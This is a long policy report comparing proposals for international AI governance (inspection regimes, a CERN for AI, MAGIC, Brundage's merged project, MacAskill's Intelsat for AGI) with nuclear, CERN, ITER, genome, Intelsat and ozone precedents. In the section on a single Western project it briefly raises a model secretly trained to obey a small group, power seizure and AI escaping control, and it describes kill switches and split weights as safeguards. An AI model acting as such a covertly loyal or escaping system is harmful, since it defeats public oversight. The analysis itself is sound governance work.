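*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of the analyses stress its limits. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what may fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so works by people who think the comparison is worthless had little chance of being included. The review shows what researchers use the comparison for, but not whether their lessons are right.

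The comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a large project needs many of them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect when hidden. The number of chips that matters also changes, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips each year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power, and Belfield admits that the case for the plan would be much weaker otherwise. If Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is right that recent gains came mainly from better algorithms, that assumption is already in doubt.

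Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors probably can't keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They could monitor the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. That is a more modest aim than the IAEA's, but still valuable if a new model can help attackers.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for finished models. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied without limit by anyone who has them. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before a model's release, when its developer has the strongest commercial reasons to hurry.

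Civilian AI may also be easier to turn to harmful use than civilian nuclear material. The IAEA checks that states don't divert material from peaceful uses to weapons, and reactor fuel usually needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb. A general-purpose model may need no such step. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for a thief. Inspectors would therefore need to do more than confirm that a model had stayed in civilian hands, and rules would have to cover what it can do and who may use it. Halting a data centre by mistake could also interrupt a great deal of harmless work.

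States ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI, so a government would have to answer for companies it may not fully understand or control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations, so that failing to report one would count as evidence of involvement. Companies may also resist inspection to protect their trade secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason in the 1990s. The small number of frontier companies would help, though, because an agency would have far fewer organisations to visit than the IAEA has sites.

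The value of being ahead may be the hardest difference between nuclear weapons and AI to deal with. Once a country can answer any nuclear attack with one of its own, more bombs add little to its security, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable limit for AI. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Neither the United States nor China has reached a similar point with AI. A shared fear of losing control of AI could give them another reason to accept limits, and inspectors could then help each government check the other's compliance.

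## One shared laboratory: CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project

Inspection would still leave each country with its own AI laboratories and reasons to hurry. Some people therefore want governments to build advanced AI together in a shared laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, where 25 member countries share the cost of particle accelerators and publish what they discover.

### How CERN works

According to a CERN brochure, CERN's founders wanted to restore European science after the war, stop researchers from leaving, and encourage peaceful collaboration. Chatham House adds that no single country could afford research on this scale. Twelve states signed CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953).

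CERN's founding treaty bars the laboratory from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Governments therefore had little to fear from a neighbour's membership, because the neighbour would learn only what was available to everyone. But a member may withhold its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. This exception hardly matters for research on subatomic particles, but in an AI laboratory it could cover nearly everything worth sharing.

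CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. *Scale of contributions for 2011* shows how this worked for Romania, which was then applying to join. Its average income was 133.0 billion Swiss francs and the members' total was 12,127.5 billion, so its share was about 1.1 percent. As a candidate, it paid 35 percent of that share. According to CERN, Germany pays the most in 2026, about 252 million francs, or 20.4 percent of the 1,232 million total. Countries that join late must also contribute to the machines that earlier members paid for, so they can't save much by waiting.

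Each member has one vote on CERN's council, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's, although Germany pays about 121 times as much. The large contributors have some protection in the finance committee, where CERN's *Annual Progress Report* (2026) needed the support of a majority of members and of countries that together pay at least 51 percent of contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 percent, so they could have blocked it if Italy had joined them.

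The treaty also protects the staff from their own governments. Staff may not take instructions from any country, and two-thirds of all member states must agree on who runs the laboratory.

Governments still want some of the money to come back to their own companies. CERN tracks this by dividing each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget (CERN's page *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*). If German companies won 15 percent of the contracts while Germany paid 20.4 percent of the budget, its score would be about 0.74. A country that scores below 1 is "poorly balanced", as Germany and Britain currently are. When the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced country, a company from a poorly balanced one can win the contract by matching that price if its own bid was within 20 percent of it (CERN's guidance for its engineers). Suppose a French company bids 1 million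 francs and a German one bids 1.15 million. The German company can win the contract by lowering its price to 1 million, so CERN spreads the work more evenly without paying more.

### ITER and work divided by nationality

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, goes much further in sharing out the work. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others pay about 9 percent each. They contribute mostly by delivering parts made by their own industries, so every member learns how to build fusion equipment.

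Europe and South Korea are each making some of the nine sections of ITER's vacuum vessel. The sections have to fit together, but engineers found that the edges of some were too uneven to weld without repairs. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. Cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. Under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and experiments with the fuel for a working reactor begin in 2039.

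The pandemic and the difficulty of building a machine that nobody had built before explain some of the delay. But the division of work made these problems harder to solve. Each member had its own agency, budget and contracts, so the central team couldn't simply replace a slow supplier.

One political advantage of the arrangement is that members find it hard to do without one another. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER, which relied on Russia for some of its magnets and other parts, kept Russia as a member.

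Governments would be tempted to divide an AI laboratory in the same way, with a data centre for each country. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues warn in *CERN for AI* that this would waste money, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly. They want at most five sites. They cite, as an example to avoid, a European alliance in which 16 countries shared less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. Larger models that handle many languages have repeatedly done better than these specialised ones.

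### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, shared its data instead of a building. Laboratories in six countries divided up the 3 billion letters of human DNA. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, their leaders agreed to put each new stretch of more than about 1,000 letters online, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use. This agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, stopped laboratories from withholding their data and made the sequence harder to patent.

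Two years later a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's budget, and sell access to its database. The public project responded with more money and earlier deadlines. Celera could download the public data every day and add it to its own, but the public laboratories could not see Celera's. Even so, the two sides announced their first drafts together in June 2000. The free sequence left Celera with less and less to sell, and in 2005 it made its data public.

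The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes Celera had temporarily held as intellectual property attracted about 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than similar genes that had always been public. This is good evidence that openness made the project more valuable to the world. The project also shows that a public laboratory can compete with a private one while giving away all its results.

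AI would be a harder case than the genome, which was finite. Once the public project had published the whole sequence, Celera had nothing left to keep secret. A frontier model loses its lead within months, so a public AI laboratory would have to keep catching up, while its private rivals combined each advance it published with their own secret ones. Publishing a model's weights can also help an attacker far more than publishing the genome did.

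### Four projects called "CERN for AI"

The least ambitious kind of "CERN for AI" is a centre for safety research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, supports one in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. Ho and colleagues also propose an AI Safety Project, separate from the body that would give countries access to advanced AI.

A public frontier laboratory would build the most capable models itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build these models together to depend less on the two leading countries, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The European version aims more narrowly to help Europe's economy catch up. In the most radical version, one organisation would replace all the others at the frontier. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* calls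 this organisation the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and proposes making it illegal for anyone else to do high-risk work on advanced AI.

| Version | What happens to existing AI companies | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research centre | They carry on, and give researchers access to their models | The companies' cooperation |
| Public frontier laboratory | They gain a public competitor | Computing power and staff, year after year |
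| European catch-up project | They gain a European competitor, which may also supply European firms | Money from European governments |
| Single global developer | They must stop frontier work or join | Worldwide enforcement |

These projects would affect the AI race very differently. A safety centre would add no competitor, a public or European laboratory would add one, and a single developer would leave only one. A politician who promises a CERN for AI therefore tells voters very little without saying which of these projects is meant.

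### A European blueprint

The most detailed design comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Juijn and colleagues wrote its first report in 2024, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a plan for an institution. The laboratory's mission would be to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The first report advised against trying to beat American companies at their own methods, so the laboratory would make several bets on neglected ones, such as AI whose designers can prove mathematically that it will stay within set limits.

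Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's paired chips, at €65,000 each
- €5 billion for the connections between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
- €2.5 billion for electricity and other running costs

The three-year budget was calculated as the price of matching the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. It is now far too low, since it would cover less than a year of Anthropic's current spending on computing. New methods might need less computing, but the laboratory would also need computing to attract the researchers who could invent them.

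The research would follow two tracks. In the first, programme directors would have five to seven years and considerable freedom to fund teams at universities and companies, as directors do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the second, in-house teams would do sensitive work under strict security. This would give many countries some of the research without splitting the most important training runs among them, which is a sensible answer to the problem ITER had.

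A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would control the laboratory. Each representative's voting power would depend partly on how much their country had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. Petropoulos and colleagues chose political representatives because AI is already political, and they thought governments would otherwise use their influence in private. One independent board of experts would check whether the work still served the mission, and another would advise on building and releasing larger models. The executive director would run the laboratory from day to day.

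EU countries would share full membership with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the laboratory under EU law as a "joint undertaking", because negotiating a treaty like CERN's takes years. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. It then had trouble hiring specialists, partly because it had restricted its terms of employment.

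The laboratory would publish its models as long as that was safe, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous on its own computers for paying customers. The blueprint keeps little of CERN except joint public funding and joint control. It drops CERN's duty to publish and its equal votes, and adds commercial income.

### What the European Union has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to set up a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. So far, this has led to RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a network that helps scientists use AI and do research on it. The Commission launched RAISE in November 2025 with €107 million for a pilot, about 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues asked for.

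In February 2025 the Commission said it would raise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for larger computing sites called "AI gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is much closer to the scale of the blueprint, but the sites are for companies and researchers to use, and the Commission would not build the models itself.

Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that such schemes fall far short of a real CERN for AI and calls for one pan-European research centre. Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* proposes that RAISE itself develop general-purpose models, which already do better than specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness. Pataki and Reddel's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that catching up gets more expensive the longer Europe waits. That is right, but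 the same trend means that a laboratory would need a larger budget every year just to keep up.

### Merging the leading projects

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, starts from the opposite end. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would have the leading companies and countries gradually merge their work into one civilian project, which would take four steps:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable attackers.
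2. Pool research on safety, and agree on how to test stronger models.
3. Combine computing power, staff and secret methods to build AI well beyond human abilities.
4. Distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the AI.

Security comes first because a project that pooled everyone's secrets would be a prime target for spies. Brundage suggests each staff member might know only part of the methods, so that one thief or defector couldn't take everything. But he admits this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

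The main benefit of merging would be time. If the leading companies stopped competing with one another and nobody else was close behind, they could delay a dangerous model without being overtaken. The second condition is hard to meet because Chinese developers are only months behind. Brundage wants the United States to start the project but thinks it will have to address China's role before long. If China stayed out, Brundage expects it would have fewer researchers than the project and, for a few years, fewer chips. That might give the project enough of a lead, but China could also take a merger of American companies as proof that Washington was serious about racing.

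Companies could join in small steps. One might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its commitment to 3 percent. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, no company would risk much in any one round. Companies could also sign a contract that took effect only when enough others had signed. In the United States, companies would probably need special permission under competition law.

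A merged project would hold enormous power, so Brundage wants to centralise the work without centralising control over it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions, because a country with its own secret project could otherwise vote to slow the joint one. Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He suggests leaving companies to do whatever they do better and planning in advance how to close the project.

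He is least sure about military uses, and considers letting the project do defensive military work. That would abandon CERN's rule against military work, which made CERN easy to join.

### How AI differs from particle physics

When CERN was founded, nobody was selling discoveries about subatomic particles, so governments could publish them without hurting a company or losing tax revenue. AI companies have investors who expect large profits, and a government that wanted their best work would have to pay them, force them or offer them something better. A public AI laboratory would also face stronger competitors than the Human Genome Project did, because Celera was a start-up with no finished product when it challenged the project, while the AI companies have more than a billion users between them.

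Particle physics also had little military value by the time CERN opened, since the countries with atomic bombs didn't need its accelerators to improve them. Frontier AI can help with cyberattacks and weapons, so relative gains matter much more. Members that trust one another might still share it, but sharing would be far harder for the United States and China.

AI equipment also needs replacing much sooner than CERN's. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and is still running, while Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. Members of a shared AI laboratory would have to re-equip it every few years, and each new bill would give a disappointed government an opportunity to leave.

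The World Wide Web, CERN's greatest commercial success, shows a limit of the model. It began there in 1989, and CERN gave the software away. Juijn and colleagues cite an estimate that the web accounts for 2.9 percent of the world economy, yet American companies have earned much of the money. CERN shares knowledge very well but was never meant to share income. An AI laboratory that promised to share both would also need licences, shares or taxes.

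The comparison works best for safety research. A method that makes models more reliable has a smaller market than the models, and publishing it usually does little harm. The main difficulty is still getting access to the companies' best models. Brundage suggests letting outside scientists study a model's inner workings on site, or through a connection that doesn't give them a copy. Companies might agree to this more readily than to a merger.

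### Whether rules should come first

Some campaigners for an AI treaty regard a shared laboratory as a distraction. They think governments would probably build just another competitor, which would do little for safety. Merging all the leading companies would help, they say, but is politically out of reach. They think the world already knows enough to ban the most dangerous work and mainly lacks the will to enforce a ban. So they want governments to agree on red lines first, then set up inspectors, and consider a laboratory later, if at all.

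Supporters of a shared laboratory reply that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so inspectors would lack reliable tests. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe can't rely on regulation alone, or on profit-seeking foreign companies, to solve a scientific problem. They add that governments have less influence over a technology they don't help build. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that its atomic authority do research for a similar reason.

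History doesn't show which should come first. CERN opened three years before the IAEA, and neither depended on the other. The IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work, so an institution can come before the rules it enforces.

Whether inspectors must be in place before a shared laboratory opens depends on which kind of laboratory governments want. A single global developer would need them from the start, because every member would have to know that nobody was secretly training a rival model. So would Brundage's third step, at which companies would give up the secrets that protect them from one another. A safety centre could open without inspectors and begin by designing the tests they would later use.

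## Joint ownership of a commercial system: Intelsat

CERN was easy to share partly because it had nothing to sell. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites and sold telephone and television links over it. The countries that used the network also owned it. They invested money, voted in proportion to their shares and earned a return. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks governments could build AGI together in a similar way.

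### Why Washington shared its satellites

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in 1961. But the United States was well ahead in communications satellites, so a global satellite network offered President Kennedy a quick victory in the space race. He announced the network in May 1961, in the same speech that set the goal of a moon landing.

The US government could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons why the government chose an international project. It wanted a quick victory in the space race. It also wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union could, and a network imposed on them would have made poor propaganda. Finally, it wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, from building its own system.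 AT&T's satellites needed expensive ground stations, so the company would probably have served mainly rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc instead. The US government kept the talks small and outside the UN, because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The members signed interim agreements in August 1964 and launched their first satellite in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

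### One member's investment, vote and return

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) put the cost of the system at $200 million. Comsat, which represented the United States and managed the satellites, held a 61 percent share. Britain held 8.4 percent, France and West Germany held 6.1 percent each, and 15 smaller members held the rest. Negotiators had based these shares on international telephone traffic.

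Britain therefore had to invest $16.8 million and received 8.4 votes out of 100. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, which Comsat had by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as setting budgets and charges, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of Comsat's. Britain and France could supply those votes together, but Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. For some of these decisions the requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days, so those three countries could then help Washington overcome European opposition.

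Members earned their return from the charges for using the satellites. Suppose users paid $50 million in a year to cover $20 million in running costs, $20 million to repay the members' capital and $10 million as a return on it. Britain would receive 8.4 percent of the last two amounts, or $2.52 million. If it also accounted for 8.4 percent of the use, it would pay $4.2 million in charges, for a net cost of $1.68 million, which is its share of the running costs. If it accounted for only 4 percent of the use, it would pay $2 million and receive $520,000 more than it paid, because heavier users would be paying for its capital.

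### How the American majority ended

Under the interim agreements, new members could take no more than 17 percent of the shares, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 percent. In return for this majority, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, when all sides expected its technological lead to have shrunk.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect in 1973. Each member's investment now followed its use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 percent, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every year. A member whose use grew faster than the others' had to pay for a larger share. No member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so a country with 40 percent could usually block them. But a proposal also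 passed if all but three board members supported it, regardless of how many votes those three had, so the United States could no longer veto a decision by itself.

Comsat stopped managing Intelsat in 1979. By 1996 Comsat's share had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest, according to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Soviet technology lagged, and most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic. From 1965, the United States had also protected Intelsat by prohibiting launches of competing communications satellites in the country. Western Europe could not launch commercial communications satellites on its own rockets until Ariane in 1979.

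Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional satellite systems then took some of its customers, and undersea fibre-optic cables took most of its telephone business. Intelsat had to charge every country the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. GAO's *Telecommunications* reported that many members came to think this requirement made it hard for Intelsat to compete, but that most governments in developing countries feared losing basic services if Intelsat changed. By then the Cold War was over and rich countries had lost interest in paying for influence. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

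A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to protect the public service that Intelsat had promised, but it depends on the company for its budget. In *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO's director general complains that Intelsat pays far less than it owes, which leaves ITSO "hamstrung". When the member governments gave up their ownership, they lost their best means of making the company keep its promise.

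### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets out his plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He offers it as a best guess and expects many details to be wrong. The project would have nine founding countries. Five are English-speaking allies that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because of their role in making chips.

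| Who holds the shares | Percentage of shares |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23 |

Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies and individuals would have no votes. The United States could make most decisions alone, much as it could in Intelsat's early years and would in Belfield's allied project. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds.

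The allies' votes might count for less than that suggests. If companies bought the full 23 percent of shares on sale, and nonvoting shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The only check on major decisions would then be the rule about founders, under which Washington would still need the support of five of the other eight.

Enforcing the treaty would also count as a major decision. Other countries would have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never vote to punish the United States for breaking it. MacAskill copied the voting rules of 1964 more closely than those of 1973, which allowed a nearly unanimous board to overrule the United States.

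### Who would receive the money

Countries would be in good standing if they stayed below a limit on training runs and didn't attack members. Together, they would receive 10 percent of the profits without having to invest. Half of this share would be divided equally among them, and half according to population.

Suppose the project made $5 trillion a year, like the company in the Windfall Clause example. The 10 percent would come to $500 billion, close to the $488 billion the clause would raise. If 200 countries with 8 billion people qualified, a country of 200 million would receive $7.5 billion, or $37.50 per person. A country of 400,000 would receive about $1.26 billion, or more than $3,100 per person. Most of the world's poor live in large countries, so dividing all the money by population would help them more.

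Intelsat never distributed profits on this scale. Its permanent agreement set members' return as close as possible to the cost of borrowing, plus an allowance for risk, so most of the gains went to users through lower prices. MacAskill's project could do the same by charging little for AI, but its shareholders, including the poor countries that rely on their 10 percent, would then earn much less.

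Countries in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade with members.

### Keeping a monopoly without letting one country seize it

Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to show that the resulting model couldn't do much to automate AI research. This would give the project an effective monopoly on AGI, so it could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. The project would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs as algorithms improve, and MacAskill's draft treaty allows it to do so.

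To stop Washington from taking over the project once it had built AGI, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

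These protections are stronger than the voting rules because they don't depend on the US government's consent each time. But a model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, and half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could try to disable the switches. MacAskill says the weights should be divided "if technically feasible". Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a government with the best AI and physical control of the machines.

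The draft treaty, like Intelsat's, is interim. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In the 1960s a promise to renegotiate was worth having because other countries expected to catch up with the United States. AGI could instead increase the American lead, leaving the allies with less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first.

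### A stricter monopoly

MAGIC, the plan for a single global developer, would go further than Intelsat for AGI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) want governments to ban everyone else from training models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and adds a worldwide cap on computing.

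MacAskill's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If they failed, MAGIC would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which it could give to every member at little extra cost.

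MAGIC would also have a different political basis, since the United States and China could launch it together, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, with membership open to all. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide membership would make secrets harder to keep, so only selected researchers would do the most advanced work. They deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to this. MacAskill gives up much of MAGIC's fairness and caution to make an agreement more likely.

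### Whether one project would hold too much power

The strongest reason to doubt both plans comes from Forethought's own *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them is doing something wrong, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, so the rest of the world can use those models. A single project could keep its best model for itself. Its leaders would probably work closely with the US president, and somebody could secretly train the AI to obey a small group. Few outsiders would know enough to find out. In the worst case, that group could seize permanent control of the country.

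Merging would also slow the race less than it first appears. As with Brundage's plan, China might speed up in response, and the project would be a prime target for spies, although they would have fewer security systems to attack. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it harder to pause.

Forethought also argues that the rising cost of training doesn't make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could keep several projects and regulate them, for example by requiring the leader to sell models somewhat weaker than its best one. The case for one project would be stronger if regulation couldn't slow the companies down, or if AI was more likely to escape control than Forethought's researchers think. They put that risk below 10 percent.

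A single project would be safer if it answered to foreign governments as well as Washington. MacAskill argues that members of a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear losing power to the others. He adds that most leaders of democracies don't want to become dictators, so a typical member would oppose a coup. But typical members would have a say only on a few major decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan limits their influence so that the project can act quickly. The list of major decisions doesn't clearly cover how staff use a model inside the project before its release, when a small group could do the most damage.

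Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. If that is at all likely, a 52 percent share for one country is very hard to justify, even with vetoes on the largest questions. Shared control addresses the objection to a purely American project much better than it addresses the objection to having only one project. MacAskill says one of his main doubts about his own plan is that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

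### Why Washington would share its lead again

MacAskill first answers that the United States would give up very little. It would keep a majority and gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from its allies. Sharing costs would be strongly appealing because the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, of which the other eight founders would contribute $150 billion for their 15 percent share.

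His second answer is that the allies could apply pressure by withholding chip-making equipment, closing their markets to American AI or starting a project of their own. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that American chip designers can't currently do without. But the most important chip manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group to make the project more acceptable to China. Excluding Taiwan removes one of the best bargaining tools the group could have had.

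MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks they would become more believable if governments expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, because the allies would then fear losing all their power. American officials would also be least willing to share AI in that situation. If they expected AI to be only another technology like electricity, they would have less to fear from sharing it, but the allies would have less reason to make threats.

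In the 1960s the United States had to persuade other countries to build ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, because an international telephone network is useless unless other countries connect to it. But a country could use AGI within its own borders without other countries' help. The need for chips gives American allies some of the influence that ground stations once did, though that influence would shrink if the United States learned to make the chips itself. Intelsat shows that the United States can see an advantage in sharing a lead, but it had much less to lose by sharing satellites than it would by sharing AGI.

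### What China would accept

China could join later and buy shares, or stay outside in good standing. Either way, it would need the project's permission to train frontier models. Even without investing, it would receive roughly 0.9 percent of the profits because of its population of about 1.4 billion. If it bought all the shares on sale, 23 percent of the total, the United States could still outvote it on every ordinary decision.

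China is only months behind in AI and would be a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was in satellites. A promise from a body that its rival controls is very unlikely to persuade China to give up its own frontier work. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan is less likely to include China than a UN project would be, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

China might find membership more attractive on terms such as a veto on major decisions and a share of the switches and encrypted weights. But MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he presumed Washington would refuse, and Washington would probably object to these terms for the same reason. MAGIC would offer China a more equal place, but the United States would have to give up control. As drafted, Intelsat for AGI is a plan for the United States and its allies to win the race and partly compensate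 the countries that lose.

### Whether the companies could be absorbed

MacAskill's project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, as Comsat hired contractors to build satellites, so it wouldn't need to nationalise them. The companies would get larger training runs than they could afford alone, and could buy shares in the project. But the project would own the models, and a company without a contract would have to stop developing frontier AI.

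The United States has displaced a powerful company in this way before. When Congress created Comsat, it reserved half the shares for AT&T and other telephone companies, which also chose six of the fifteen directors. But AT&T lost only a plan for a new business and kept its telephone network, while AI companies would lose control of their main product. The government also has much less to bargain with than in the 1960s, when it had done much of the early satellite research and controlled the rockets.

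The US government would therefore have to pay the companies a great deal or force them to take part. They might resist less if the project only trained and tested the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them, as Forethought suggests. Competition among those companies would help keep prices down, but they would all depend on the project for their next model.

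## Treaties that divide benefits: ozone, the deep seabed and vaccines

Countries paid for the Intelsat satellite links they used, but nobody can charge for the ozone layer, which shields every country from ultraviolet light, including those that do nothing to protect it. A government can therefore leave the cost to others, which economists call free riding. It can also refuse to join until the others offer better terms.

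An agreement on AI would face both problems. A country that kept training frontier models while others held back would benefit from the extra safety and could also take the others' customers. Treaties on ozone, the deep seabed and vaccines have had very different results in dealing with free riders and holdouts.

### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

Refrigerators and aerosol cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The economist Scott Barrett thinks most treaties change very little. His book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), which uses the protocol as a leading example, argues that states mostly follow their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives to make cooperation worthwhile.

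Suppose ten similar countries use a chemical that damages the ozone layer. A country that gives it up loses 3 units but brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten give it up, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. But a country that keeps using it while the other nine give it up gets 9. Each country does better by 2 if it keeps using the chemical, however many others give it up, so none gives it up and everyone gets 0.

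Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.5 for each member.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no trade ban | Payoff from staying out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

With the trade ban, a country does better by joining once more than four others have joined. If fewer have joined, an outsider loses too little trade to make joining worthwhile. The ban thus turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which countries cooperate if they expect enough others to. The Montreal Protocol gave them that assurance by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the regulated chemicals, had ratified it.

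UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990. An earlier wording of the article, also on the Secretariat's website, banned developing countries from exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993 and set out plans for a ban on importing products that contained them. Governments considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, but experts decided this would not be feasible.

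Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to carry out their threat to impose the ban. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained by carrying it out, whereas a penalty that hurts the countries imposing it is much less credible. Without the ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have undone the members' cuts and taken business from their companies.

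### Paying poor countries to take part

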